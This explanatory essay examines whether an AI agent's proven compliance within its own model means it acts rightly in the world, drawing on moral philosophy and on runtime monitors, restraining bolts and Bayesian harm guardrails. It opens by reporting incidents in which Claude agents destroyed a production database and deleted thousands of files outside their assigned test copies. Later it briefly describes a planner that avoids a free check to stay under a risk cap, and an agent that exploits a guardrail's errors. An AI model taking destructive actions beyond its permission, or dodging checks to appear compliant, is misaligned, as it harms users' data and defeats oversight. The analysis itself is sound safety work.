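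Other incidents in 2026 followed a similar pattern. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the agent had instructions to change only a test copy, but a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, connected the copy to the real files. These reports don't give the number of similar tasks that went well, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen.

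According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model for the PocketOS deletion. Access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach production from staging, Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. If the token had worked only in staging, the request would have failed whatever the agent believed about the volume.

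## Judging wrongdoing by the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs

An agent can comply with a ban in its own model and still enter a forbidden state in the real world. Whether it acted wrongly depends on whether we judge it by the facts, the evidence or its own beliefs. Philosophers have argued for about a century over which standard determines what someone ought to do. A compliance proof by itself settles only whether the agent acted wrongly judged by its own beliefs.

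### Ross changes his mind

W. D. Ross, whose theory of prima facie duties underlies the ethical principle with duties and penalties, defended two of the three standards within nine years. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman (2007) traces Ross's change of view through one of Ross's own examples. You lend someone a book on Monday, and the borrower promises to return it by Friday. The question is what exactly the borrower has to do.

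In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued that someone who has to return your book by Friday does their duty only if it reaches you by then. They have done their duty even if they packed the book carelessly, as long as it arrives on time, but not if they packed it carefully and the post lost it. Ross wrote that "success and failure are the only test". On this view, carelessness is morally bad but separate from duty.

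Ross gave up this answer in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), persuaded by H. A. Prichard's lecture "Duty and Ignorance of Fact". He now held that people ought to do what they believe best suits their situation, so the borrower's duty was to try to return the book. One example, which draws heavily on Prichard, is a driver coming out of a side road onto a main road. Surely the driver has to slow down whether or not there is traffic on the main road, because there might be some. If duty depended on the facts, the driver would have to slow down only when there was traffic.

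Ross also argued that an act can't be a duty unless it is reasonable, that people who fail in their duty deserve blame, and that people can always know whether they are doing their duty. Zimmerman finds none of this convincing. He objects that someone can do wrong without deserving blame, because they may have an excuse, and that the claim about always knowing needs its own argument. He adds that ruling out the facts as the standard wouldn't establish that the agent's beliefs are the standard.

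Zimmerman's objections to the belief standard are stronger. That standard would make any act right, however vile, if the agent believed it was best. Someone with no opinion about what was best would have no duties. And a conscientious person would have no reason to investigate what they ought to do, because whatever they already believed would settle it.

Similar problems arise for machines. If the car were judged by its beliefs, designers could make it innocent by deleting the transition to a crowd from its model. The objection about vile acts applies more directly to compliance in the model than to Parfit's belief-relative standard. Parfit's standard uses the agent's factual beliefs but not its moral ones. Compliance in the model uses the agent's own moral labels as well as its probabilities, so it is closer to Ross's later view. The smart home that left people in a burning building because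 it labelled switching on the lights as bad would meet Ross's standard.

Zimmerman instead judges by the evidence, holding that people ought to do whatever gives them the best prospect of acting suitably, given the evidence available to them. The borrower should therefore use the delivery service that the evidence favours, whatever they think of it. If the book then gets lost, the borrower has still done their duty.

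### The drug case and the miners

G. E. Moore judged acts by their actual results. His reply to the side-road example is that a driver who pulls out onto an empty road without slowing down deserves blame but has done nothing wrong. Zimmerman thinks this reply fails because of a case by Frank Jackson.

Spelman (2017), in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*, quotes the case. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, yet she knows that A is not the best treatment. If her duty were to prescribe the drug that is in fact best, she would be certain that prescribing A breached it. Moore's reply doesn't help, because prescribing A seems to be the right choice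 and not merely an excusable one.

The miners case has the same structure. Donald Regan discussed an early version in 1980, and Derek Parfit made it well known. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić 2013) discusses a version in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and flood water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, the water divides and drowns only the miner lowest down.

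| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Suppose the rescuers block neither shaft and later learn that the miners were in A. They can now tell that, by the fact-relative standard, they should have blocked A, because that would have saved one more life. Knowing this is useful, since it might lead the rescue service to buy equipment that can locate people underground.

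But during the flood, nobody can follow the instruction "block the shaft the miners are in", because nobody knows which shaft that is. The rescuers could choose the act most likely to be right by the facts. That rule would have them block one of the shafts, which has a 50 percent chance of being the best act, rather than block neither, which is never the best. Over a hundred such accidents, the rule would save about 500 miners, whereas blocking neither would save 900. With ten miners at risk, blocking one shaft saves more people on average than the nine saved by blocking neither only if the rescuers are more than 90 percent sure where the miners are.

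A formal moral principle can go wrong in the same way. Suppose designers cap the probability that anyone dies at 50 percent. Blocking neither shaft fails the check because it is certain to cause a death, but blocking one shaft at random passes. If the designers instead set a penalty of 1 per death and a tolerance of 1, blocking neither passes with an expected penalty of 1, and blocking either shaft fails with an expected penalty of 5. The principle has to account for how bad each violation is, as well as how likely.

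Andrić argues that the evidence still determines what the rescuers should have done even after everyone knows the facts. If they gamble on shaft A and all ten miners survive, we are glad of the result but still think that the rescuers took an irresponsible risk. When people say "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", they mean only that this would turn out best. (Andrić calls this position subjectivism, although the argument relies on the rescuers' evidence, and their beliefs match it.)

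Andrić contrasts the miners with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both. When Oedipus learns the truth, he judges his acts wrong, although they had seemed right on the best evidence he had. Andrić leaves open why the two cases seem so different. One difference is that the rescuers know they are taking a risk and Oedipus doesn't. A car that drives at normal speed despite a 49 percent probability of heavy traffic is like a rescuer who takes a known risk. The car outside the school is more like Oedipus, because in its model the street cannot fill up.

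### Wrong but blameless

Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, defends the fact-relative standard with some qualifications. In his central example, Gomez is looking for her wallet in the dark, and Chen can help by switching on the light. Chen has no way of knowing that someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Most people at first think Chen does nothing wrong by flipping the switch. Graham replies that Chen acts wrongly but is not to blame.

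According to Graham, such cases are common. If you leave a party with someone else's jacket because it looks exactly like yours, you violate the owner's rights, but the owner's indignation would be out of place. Chen would even deserve blame for *not* flipping the switch, because as far as she knows, she would be refusing to help Gomez for no reason.

A common objection to this standard is that people can't use it when they are uncertain. Graham replies that a selfish person who thinks only pleasure and pain determine how well a life goes also holds a theory about facts, not beliefs. That person can still use the theory under uncertainty by estimating the pleasure and pain in each possible outcome and applying a reasonable decision theory. Graham argues that a conscientious person can do the same with a moral theory about facts.

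This also suggests an answer to the drug case. *Moral Decision Guides* reports that virtually everyone, including Graham, agrees that a conscientious Jill would choose the drug that only relieves the complaint. A defender of the fact-relative standard can explain this choice by saying that conscientious people care about how serious a wrong is, and don't just try to minimise the chance of doing wrong. Jill therefore prescribes the partial cure, which is certain to be a small wrong, rather than take an even chance of prescribing a fatal drug, which would be a terrible one.

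With this addition, Graham and Zimmerman recommend the same drug and disagree mainly about whether prescribing it is wrong. That disagreement still matters for what the agent owes to other people. Zimmerman adapts Jackson's case to a doctor driving to a patient. Route A takes 30 minutes. Of routes B and C, one takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. If the doctor tosses a coin between B and C and happens to pick the fast route, the doctor arrives early but has still wronged the patient by gambling recklessly. In the same way, a car that speeds past a school on unreliable evidence wrongs the people there even if the street stays empty.

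The evidence standard is harder to accept when a careful agent causes harm. On Zimmerman's view, you have no right to receive your book by Friday, only a right that the borrower give you the best prospect of receiving it. By the same reasoning, if a car follows the best available evidence and still hits a child, its behaviour violates none of the child's rights. Graham's view makes it easier to explain why the family has a complaint. But even on Zimmerman's view, the child's interests have suffered, and a law or an insurance policy can provide compensation even if no one did wrong.

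### More than one "ought"

Some philosophers think each standard defines a different sense of "ought". Dorsey (2012), in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*, gives the example of a court that convicts Dave of murder on strong evidence. It later emerges that Miles framed him. Most people would say the court made the right decision on its evidence but did the wrong thing. Dorsey takes this as support for both an objective and a subjective "ought", with the objective one more fundamental.

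In *Do the Right Thing*, Mason (2017) accepts three senses of "right": what is actually best, what is reasonable given the uncertainty, and what the agent is trying to do from their own point of view. Mason uses Holly Smith's example to show that the evidence standard can't replace the one based on the agent's point of view. An agent knows that one of two acts is right by the evidence and the other is terrible, but can't tell which is which. A third act is acceptable, though certainly not the best by the evidence, and the agent should choose it. An agent can face this problem when working out what the evidence supports takes more time or skill than the agent has, as when a planner has to act before it finishes its calculations.

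Zimmerman objects, and Graham agrees, that people who wonder what to do are asking one question. If someone tells them that objectively they ought to do one thing and subjectively another, they still need to know which to do. This is a good objection to giving both answers to a rescuer who is deciding how to use the sandbags. It has less force in the case of an accident investigator, who may want to know both whether the rescuers chose reasonably and which choice would have saved everyone.

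Spelman defends the belief standard by distinguishing "should" from "moral obligation". If Jill later learns that drug B was the cure, she may well say that she should have prescribed it, but she wouldn't say that she had violated a moral obligation. Spelman concludes that obligations don't depend on the facts, and also argues that they depend on the agent's beliefs rather than the evidence. The facts still determine which act was morally best. Spelman accepts that this makes moral wrongdoing rare, and even that an atrocity is permissible if the person who orders it believes it is best. The distinction between "should" and "moral obligation" counts against the fact-relative standard, but the drug case gives no reason to prefer beliefs to evidence, because Jill's beliefs match her evidence.

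### When knowing the objective "ought" doesn't help

John Horty, and later Aldo Iván Ramírez Abarca and Jan Broersen, developed logics that have separate operators for objective and subjective obligation. In these logics, "the rescuers objectively ought to block shaft A" and "the rescuers subjectively ought not to block shaft A" can both be true. The difficult question is how the two operators are related.

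Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, write OO(X) for "the agent objectively ought to do X" and SO(X) for "the agent subjectively ought to do X". If K stands for "the agent knows that", a natural rule connecting them is

K(OO(X)) → SO(X).

If you know that you objectively ought to do something, you subjectively ought to do it. For example, if the rescuers know that the miners are in A, they know that they objectively ought to block A, so they subjectively ought to block it.

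Muñoz and Spencer argue that the rule fails when the rescuers don't know where the miners are. In their version of the case, there are 100 miners, and 90 survive if the rescuers block neither shaft.

1. If the miners are in A, the rescuers objectively ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers objectively ought to block B.
2. Blocking A is a way of blocking a shaft, and so is blocking B. If you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever it entails, just as someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France.
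3. So wherever the miners are, the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft, and they know this.
4. By the rule, they subjectively ought to block a shaft. But they shouldn't, because a wrong guess would kill everyone.

The obvious response is to reject the second step, which has some well-known apparent counterexamples. In one, a professor ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but would in fact accept and never write it. It seems wrong to say that this professor ought to accept. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the miners case is different, because someone who knew all the facts would advise the rescuers to block the right shaft, and would thereby advise them to block a shaft.

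The example is a weaker objection to the rule if X has to be a specific action. Rescuers who know that they objectively ought to block A can block A. The rule misleads them only when they know that the best act is one of a group but not which one. In an MDP, the action list would contain "block A", "block B" and "block neither", but not "block a shaft". Designers can still recreate the problem by writing rules for groups of actions. For example, a car may have established that swerving is better than braking, but not whether the gap is on the left or the right. A rule that made it swerve whenever it had established that swerving was best would make it guess the direction.

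The rescuers also can't conclude from logic alone that they ought to block neither shaft. Horty's logic and that of Abarca and Broersen rank actions by dominance. One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every relevant situation and better in some. If the miners could be in either shaft, no action dominates another, because blocking one shaft is best if the miners are in it and worst if they are in the other, while blocking neither is second best in both cases. To conclude that they ought to block neither, the rescuers need probabilities and a way to weigh lives against them.

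### Four ways to evaluate one principle

The moral principle ρ(π; D, E) takes its probabilities from the model D. The probabilities can therefore change while the principle and the moral labels stay the same. Suppose a rule allows the school-road car to choose normal speed in light traffic only if the probability of a sudden crowd is at most 1 percent. The car chooses normal speed, and a crowd appears.

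| Source of the probability | Probability of a sudden crowd | Does normal speed comply? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened on this trip | 1, because a crowd appeared | No |
| The true chance | 0.5 percent | Yes |
| The evidence, a town survey that recorded crowds on 2 of 100 passes | About 2 percent | No |
| The car's own model | 0 | Yes |

All four answers are correct for the probabilities they use. A compliance proof establishes only the last one.

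The fact-relative standard covers the first two rows, which can give different answers. Compliance in the world uses the true probabilities, so it corresponds to the second row. One accident therefore doesn't show that a policy broke a 1 percent limit, though it does show that the policy broke an absolute ban, because something that happened can't have had a probability of zero. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, also distinguishes objective probabilities from subjective or evidential ones when judging acts by their consequences. Ross would have rejected the second row, because he held that there are no probabilities in nature and that a statement of probability describes someone's state of mind.

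The last two rows agree if the evidence supports the car's model. The designers have to base the transition probabilities on all the relevant evidence, and the car has to update its beliefs correctly when its sensors provide more. The model also needs a state factor for anything in the evidence that affects the risk, such as the time of day. When these conditions hold, a proof that the car complies in its model also proves that it complies when judged by the evidence.

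But the evidence rarely supports one exact number. With crowds on 2 of 100 passes, the 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent. A robust MDP using this interval represents the evidence better than a model that uses only the 2 percent figure. It forbids normal speed here because the worst case in the interval, about 7 percent, is above the 1 percent limit.

The verdict also depends on whose evidence is used. Zimmerman says that people should act on the evidence available to them, and that someone with better information may have different duties. If the survey was in the town's files and the designers could have requested it, evidence was available to the designers that the car lacked. In that case, the designers broke the rule when they released the car, even though the car complied with it on the evidence it had.

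The car may also be incapable of wrongdoing in the full sense, which is another reason to look at the designers. Graham notes that morality arguably applies only to beings that have the concepts of right and wrong. A planner that solves a linear program has no such concepts. Saying it "did wrong" may then mean only that its behaviour broke the principle, and any blame would belong to people.

### Looking back from every outcome

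In hypothetical retrospection, a procedure proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, you take into account both the outcome and what you could have expected. Before deciding, you imagine looking back on your choice from each way things might turn out. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 percent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it may later regret passing up the chance to save lives, but it has no such regret if it researches the drug and fails, because the risk was worth taking.

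Their planner compares every possible outcome of each plan with the possible outcomes of the other plans. It records an objection to a plan when the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Did the plan turn out worse, according to some moral theory, than the other plan did?
- Could the agent have expected it to do worse than the other plan?

A plan's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it ends in an outcome open to objection, summed over the moral theories. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total.

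In the lost-insulin example, Hal is diabetic, and his neighbour Carla has insulin that he has no permission to take. His own supply arrives in two hours. If he waits, he has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour, so he survives both with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin now, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss is 8.4 for waiting and 5 for stealing.

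Suppose first that the planner compares only these two plans and uses a utilitarian theory, which counts only the deaths.

- Waiting is open to objection whenever Hal dies, because stealing could have turned out better and had the better expectation. Its non-acceptability is 0.84.
- Stealing is never open to objection, even if both die, because waiting had the worse expectation. Its non-acceptability is 0, so Hal should steal.

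Adding an absolute ban on stealing, with the same rank as the utilitarian theory, raises the non-acceptability of stealing to 1, because stealing violates the ban in every outcome. The non-acceptability of waiting stays at 0.84, so Hal should wait. If stakeholders rank the utilitarian theory above the ban, the utilitarian argument for stealing blocks the objection from the ban, and Hal should steal.

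Kolker and colleagues tested a larger version with 10-minute steps, in which Hal can also be arrested on the way to Carla's house. When they gave Hal's and Carla's interests equal rank, the planner chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. They suggest that the figure is above zero because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway, but their results point to the risk to Carla. Her expected loss was 1.10, which at 10 per death means an 11 percent chance that she dies. When they ranked Hal's interests first, non-acceptability fell to zero, although Hal's prospects were the same.

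Adding the ban on stealing raised the figure to 0.237, but the planner still chose to steal. This differs from the two-hour example, probably because in the larger version Hal often dies or is arrested before he can take the insulin, so fewer outcomes violate the ban.

The procedure avoids judging a choice only by its result. But the planner answers both questions with its own probabilities, so when it imagines looking back, it uses the same model it used to decide. Suppose Hal's true risk of dying is only 0.1 per hour. The probability that he dies while waiting is then 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, for an expected loss of 1.9, and he should wait. If the utilitarian planner's model has 0.6 instead of 0.1, it would still choose stealing and record no objection, even in the outcome where Carla dies, whereas a real investigator who later learned the true risk would object.

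### Avoidable ignorance

Sometimes an agent's evidence is poor because it, or someone else, failed to look for better evidence. For example, one planner skips a free traffic check to keep its belief below a cap. It complies by the evidence it has when it sets its speed, but it deliberately avoided learning more.

Zimmerman answers by separating two decisions. The doctor at the fork in the road may have had a duty to find out earlier where the roadworks were. A doctor who neglected that duty was at fault then, but still ought to take the certain route now, because it is the best choice on the available evidence.

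Holly Smith examined culpable ignorance in a 1983 essay. Suppose a doctor neglects to read a medical journal and later harms a patient with a treatment that the journal warned against. The doctor is to blame for not reading the journal, but less clearly for the harm. A colleague who skipped the same issue, but never had a patient who needed that treatment, was just as negligent and harmed nobody. If the first doctor deserves more blame, the difference is due to luck.

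Gideon Rosen later argued for a stricter condition on blame, that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. On this view, they are to blame for the ignorance only if it results from something they did while knowing that it was wrong. We can seldom be sure that this happened, so Rosen concludes that we should seldom be confident in blaming anyone. The legal theorist George Fletcher, by contrast, argues in *The Fault of Not Knowing* that negligence can be a proper basis for blame even if the person never noticed the risk.

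These positions can differ on which designers of the school-road car are to blame. Suppose one designer read a complaint about sudden crowds, knew that the street needed a survey, and put the survey off to meet a deadline. Another never thought about what happens when school lets out. In both cases, the avoidable mistake comes months before the car drives into the crowd, and the car does so for the same reason. Rosen's condition allows blame for the first designer but excuses the second, unless the second designer's ignorance results from some other wrong done knowingly. On Fletcher's view, the second can also be at fault if a reasonably careful designer would have thought about what happens when school lets out.

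## Checking the model against the world

Even a careful designer may not consider that a crowd can form when school lets out, so it helps to have checks that can expose modeling mistakes nobody foresaw. Some of these checks run while the system operates, and others compare the agent's assumptions with what people or instruments have recorded. The checks also rest on assumptions, but these are often easier to defend. For example, designers may be able to justify a limit on how fast a crowd can form, but not a zero probability that one forms.

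### Testing the model while the system runs

According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a safety proof covers a real system only as far as the model is adequate. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) therefore turn the model into a test that the system must keep passing as it runs. Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the level x, sets the net flow f into the tank, and measures again within ε seconds. The tank holds m litres, so the model limits f to at most (m − x)/ε litres per second, which cannot overfill the tank before the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the level in this model always stays between 0 and m.

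The method then has three steps:

1. The designers ask a theorem prover to show that the model can lead from one measurement to the next. The prover can't show this for arbitrary measurements, because many pairs don't fit the model. The conditions it leaves unproved are simple arithmetic, and they become the test.
2. During operation, a monitor puts each new pair of measurements into the test.
3. If a pair fails, a fallback controller takes over, for example by closing the inlet.

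For the tank, x is the earlier level, x⁺ the later one, f⁺ the chosen flow and t⁺ the time between measurements. The test is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

If the tank starts at a safe level and every pair so far has passed, the level at the latest measurement is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes the new state as inheriting the safety proof. Checking only whether the level exceeds m would not work, because the tank has already overflowed when it does.

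Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 98 litres and the controller measures the volume every 4 seconds. If it sets a flow of 0.25 litres per second, the next reading should be 99 litres. A reading of 99.4 fails the test and reveals an extra inflow of 0.1 litres per second. But the model also allows a flow of 0.5 litres per second, which should fill the tank to exactly 100 litres by the next reading. With the same extra inflow, the tank would have overflowed by 0.4 litres before the test could detect the error.

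Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks whether a command would still be safe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If the extra inflow is at most 0.1 litres per second, the monitor accepts a flow of up to 0.4. They point out that no monitor can guarantee safety if the deviation has no limit.

The fallback also has a weakness, because its safety proof uses the model that has just failed the test. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that a fallback preserves safety if it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect. For a physical deviation, their theorem assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that fitted the model, but that state has passed by the time the monitor detects the deviation. The Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian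 underneath shows how harmful a standard response can be in a situation its designers did not model.

On the school road, a camera that kept counting pedestrians would detect the crowd only after the car was already driving at normal speed in heavy traffic. For the car to slow down in time, the designers have to assume a limit on how fast a crowd can form. Suppose heavy traffic means at least 20 people, at most two people step onto the road each second, the camera counts once a second, and the car takes three seconds to slow down. The car then has to start slowing when the count reaches 12. If the last count was 11, the next is at most 13, and three seconds later there are at most 19 people on the road. If a bus lets 30 children out onto the road at once, the limit of two people per second no longer holds, and the car is not guaranteed to slow down in time.

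This kind of test suits bans better than budgets. One trip with heavy traffic is consistent with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.6, so passing the test does not confirm the model's probabilities. The test also covers only variables in the model. If ten toddlers are on the road, the count is still below 12, so a car that drives past them at normal speed passes every test.

### A separate observer with its own features

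*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for an outside authority to state a rule about things the agent can't sense. The name comes from a device in Star Wars that restricts what a droid can do. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It has information about where the items and guests are, but not about the guests' identities or ages. The rule is to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and never to serve alcohol to minors.

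- The authority writes the rule in a formal logic for sequences of events.
- A standard procedure converts the rule into an *automaton*, a simple machine whose state records which stage of the rule the agent has reached.
- At every step, the bolt reads its own sensors and updates the automaton. It gives the agent the automaton's state, and a reward when the agent satisfies the rule.
- The agent learns by trial and error, treating the automaton's state as one more feature of its surroundings.

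The main theorem is that the agent can learn an optimal policy this way without receiving the bolt's sensor readings. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to satisfy the rule after about one minute.

An optimal policy earns the most reward but may still break the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues say they do not guarantee compliance, even after training. To prove compliance, designers would need a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's features, the kind of model the method was meant to avoid.

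The theorem's proof also assumes that the bolt's next readings do not depend on its current ones, once the agent's features, the automaton's state and the action are given. This is often false. If toddlers are on the road now, they will probably still be there a second later. Whether the agent can take account of them then depends on how the authority words the rule:

- "Never drive at normal speed while toddlers are on the road." The automaton needs only two states, for "not yet broken" and "broken". Before the car accelerates, it receives "not yet broken" whether or not there are toddlers, so it has to treat both cases alike.
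- "If toddlers are on the road, do not be at normal speed at the next step." The automaton now enters a third state as soon as the bolt senses toddlers. The car receives this state and can learn to choose low speed in it.

The party robot has a related problem because the guests in its simulation sit in fixed places. The robot can learn which seat should not get alcohol without any information about age. If an adult and a child swapped seats after training, the robot could serve the child alcohol, and the bolt would register the violation only after the delivery. A bolt that could also block actions would prevent this if it judged the guests' ages correctly.

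### The worst case among plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) limit the risk of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Their method removes theories that the data have made implausible, then uses the highest estimate of harm from those that remain. If the correct theory is among them, this estimate cannot be lower than the correct one, even if most of the other theories underestimate the harm. A robust MDP also plans for the worst case, but over transition probabilities, whereas these theories can also disagree about what counts as harm.

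Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the method updates by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds a chosen threshold under at least one remaining theory.

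Suppose the designers of the school-road car consider three equally likely theories, on which the probability of a sudden crowd per pass is 0, 1 or 20 percent. After 100 passes without a crowd, the theories' probabilities are about 73 percent, 27 percent and almost zero. With α = 0.01, the first two remain, so the cautious estimate of harm is 1 percent, the higher of their two predictions. Averaging the theories would give 0.27 percent. If the threshold is 0.5 percent, the car may drive at normal speed under the average but not under the cautious estimate.

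The theorem requires α to be smaller than the acceptable chance of failure multiplied by the true theory's prior. For a 5 percent chance of failure, that product is 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017, so α = 0.01 is small enough. The probability is then at least 95 percent that the true risk never exceeds the estimate, for any action at any time. After 458 clean passes, the estimate no longer includes the 1 percent theory and falls to zero. If that theory is true, the probability of 458 clean passes is about 1 percent, which is within the 5 percent allowed.

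This result holds even if the data change over time or depend on the agent's own actions. For independent samples from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. That bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is needed.

Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. If crowds form only at the end of the school day and no theory on the list includes the time of day, the estimate can be too low when the children are there. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it lowers the priors, so α has to be smaller and the guardrail has to be more cautious. If the list is infinite, no single α is small enough for every theory on it.

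Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, for up to 25 steps. If a reward is too high, the option explodes and the game ends. With a small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With a medium α, it did about as well as averaging the theories. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of options that had a 50 percent chance of exploding.

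The test also included a guardrail that used the true theory, so its risk estimates were exact. With a threshold of 10 percent per action, the agent still often died. If every action carries a 10 percent risk, the probability of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent. Exact estimates therefore keep the total risk low only if the threshold is strict enough.

The method is still far from practical use. Realistic theories are too large to compare one by one, so a neural network would have to approximate their probabilities, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the bound and proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer path.

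### Inferring a model from behaviour

If an agent has no readable list of states and probabilities, engineers may be able to work out its model from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible if the agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals. The *depth* n of a goal is its number of steps. An agent has a *failure rate* δ if its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

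The engineers ask the agent to choose between two goals whose chances of success depend on the probability they want to find. In the version in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent repeats an action n times. One goal is met if a certain outcome occurs exactly r times, and the other if it occurs exactly r + 1 times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The engineers raise r from 0 until the agent chooses the goal with the lower number.

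Suppose the agent enters 20 roads, each with a 0.2 probability of heavy traffic. An ideal agent prefers "exactly four" to both "exactly three" and "exactly five", so the switch comes at r = 4 and the estimated probability is (4 + 0.5)/21 ≈ 0.21. An agent that planned with a probability of 0.1 would switch at r = 2, which gives an estimate of 0.12. If the engineers had counted heavy traffic on a fifth of the roads, they would notice the mismatch.

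Let P be the true probability and P̂ the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a fixed failure rate, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes goals about four times as deep. Lu and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the second does not depend on n at all. With P = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

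| Goal depth n | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.133 | 0.035 |
| 200 | 0.041 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

The newer bound is much better at moderate depths, and the older one is better only for extremely deep goals. For agents with a very small failure rate, the older method's error also shrinks at close to 1/n. Very deep goals matter little in practice, because Lu and colleagues show that, for any fixed failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent that chooses by its current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Their theorem requires good performance only on goals that involve the transition in question, so an agent can have a certified model of one junction even if it performs very badly elsewhere.

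Neither method can establish the exact zero that a ban requires. If the true probability of a sudden crowd is 0.001, both bounds at depth 200 are about 0.003, so an agent whose model leaves out crowds could pass. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn rare transitions, which are often the ones that matter for safety. They also show that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveal nothing about its transition probabilities.

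Both theorems assume a finite world that the agent observes fully and whose probabilities never change. The recovered model also has no moral labels. It might show that an agent expects heavy traffic on a fifth of roads, but not whether the agent treats driving fast through it as forbidden.

### Telling operators what the proof assumes

Svegliato and colleagues want ethical documentation to give deployers the information they need to maintain the conditions for compliance during operation. Designers can take part of this documentation directly from the proof. A ban holds in the model because certain transitions have probability zero, and designers can state each of these zeros in a plain sentence. For the school-road car, one would be "If traffic is light when the car enters a road, it stays light until the next junction."

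A parent at the school could tell the designers that the sentence is false, but few parents would find the same mistake in a table of probabilities. An operator could also act on the sentence by keeping the car off that street when school ends. Designers who use a monitor should also publish the limits it assumes, such as a maximum of two people stepping onto the road per second.

Svegliato and colleagues also want developers to seek continual feedback from people who deal with the system in many different situations. This could help with anything the proof doesn't cover. For example, none of the zeros in the car's model refers to toddlers, so a list taken from the proof would leave them out.

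### Whether the checks need checking

One objection to all these methods is that none of them compares the model with the world directly. Each check has its own inputs and categories, which can also be wrong.

| Check | What it relies on | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | Measurements of the model's variables | A gauge that is wrong by a constant amount |
| Restraining bolt | The authority's sensors and rule | A child whom the bolt classifies as an adult |
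| Bayesian bound | Recorded data and a list of theories | A harm that nobody recorded |
| Inference from behaviour | The agent's choices and a separate estimate of the truth | An estimate with the same error as the agent's model |
| Documentation | The designers' list and the operator's judgement | A condition that nobody listed |

This can happen if, for example, the tank's gauge always reads 3 litres low. When the 100-litre tank is full, the gauge shows 97, so the controller may add another 0.75 litres per second. Every test up to this point has passed, because the readings rose by exactly the expected amounts. The readings stop fitting the model only when the tank overflows and the level stops rising. Mitsch and Platzer widen their tests to allow for sensor error, but this helps here only if the designers have allowed for an error of at least 3 litres.

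The behavioural method has a similar limitation. Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs the true probability of a transition as an input to certify it. The algorithm can show that an agent's model agrees with a traffic survey, but someone still has to make sure the survey is accurate.

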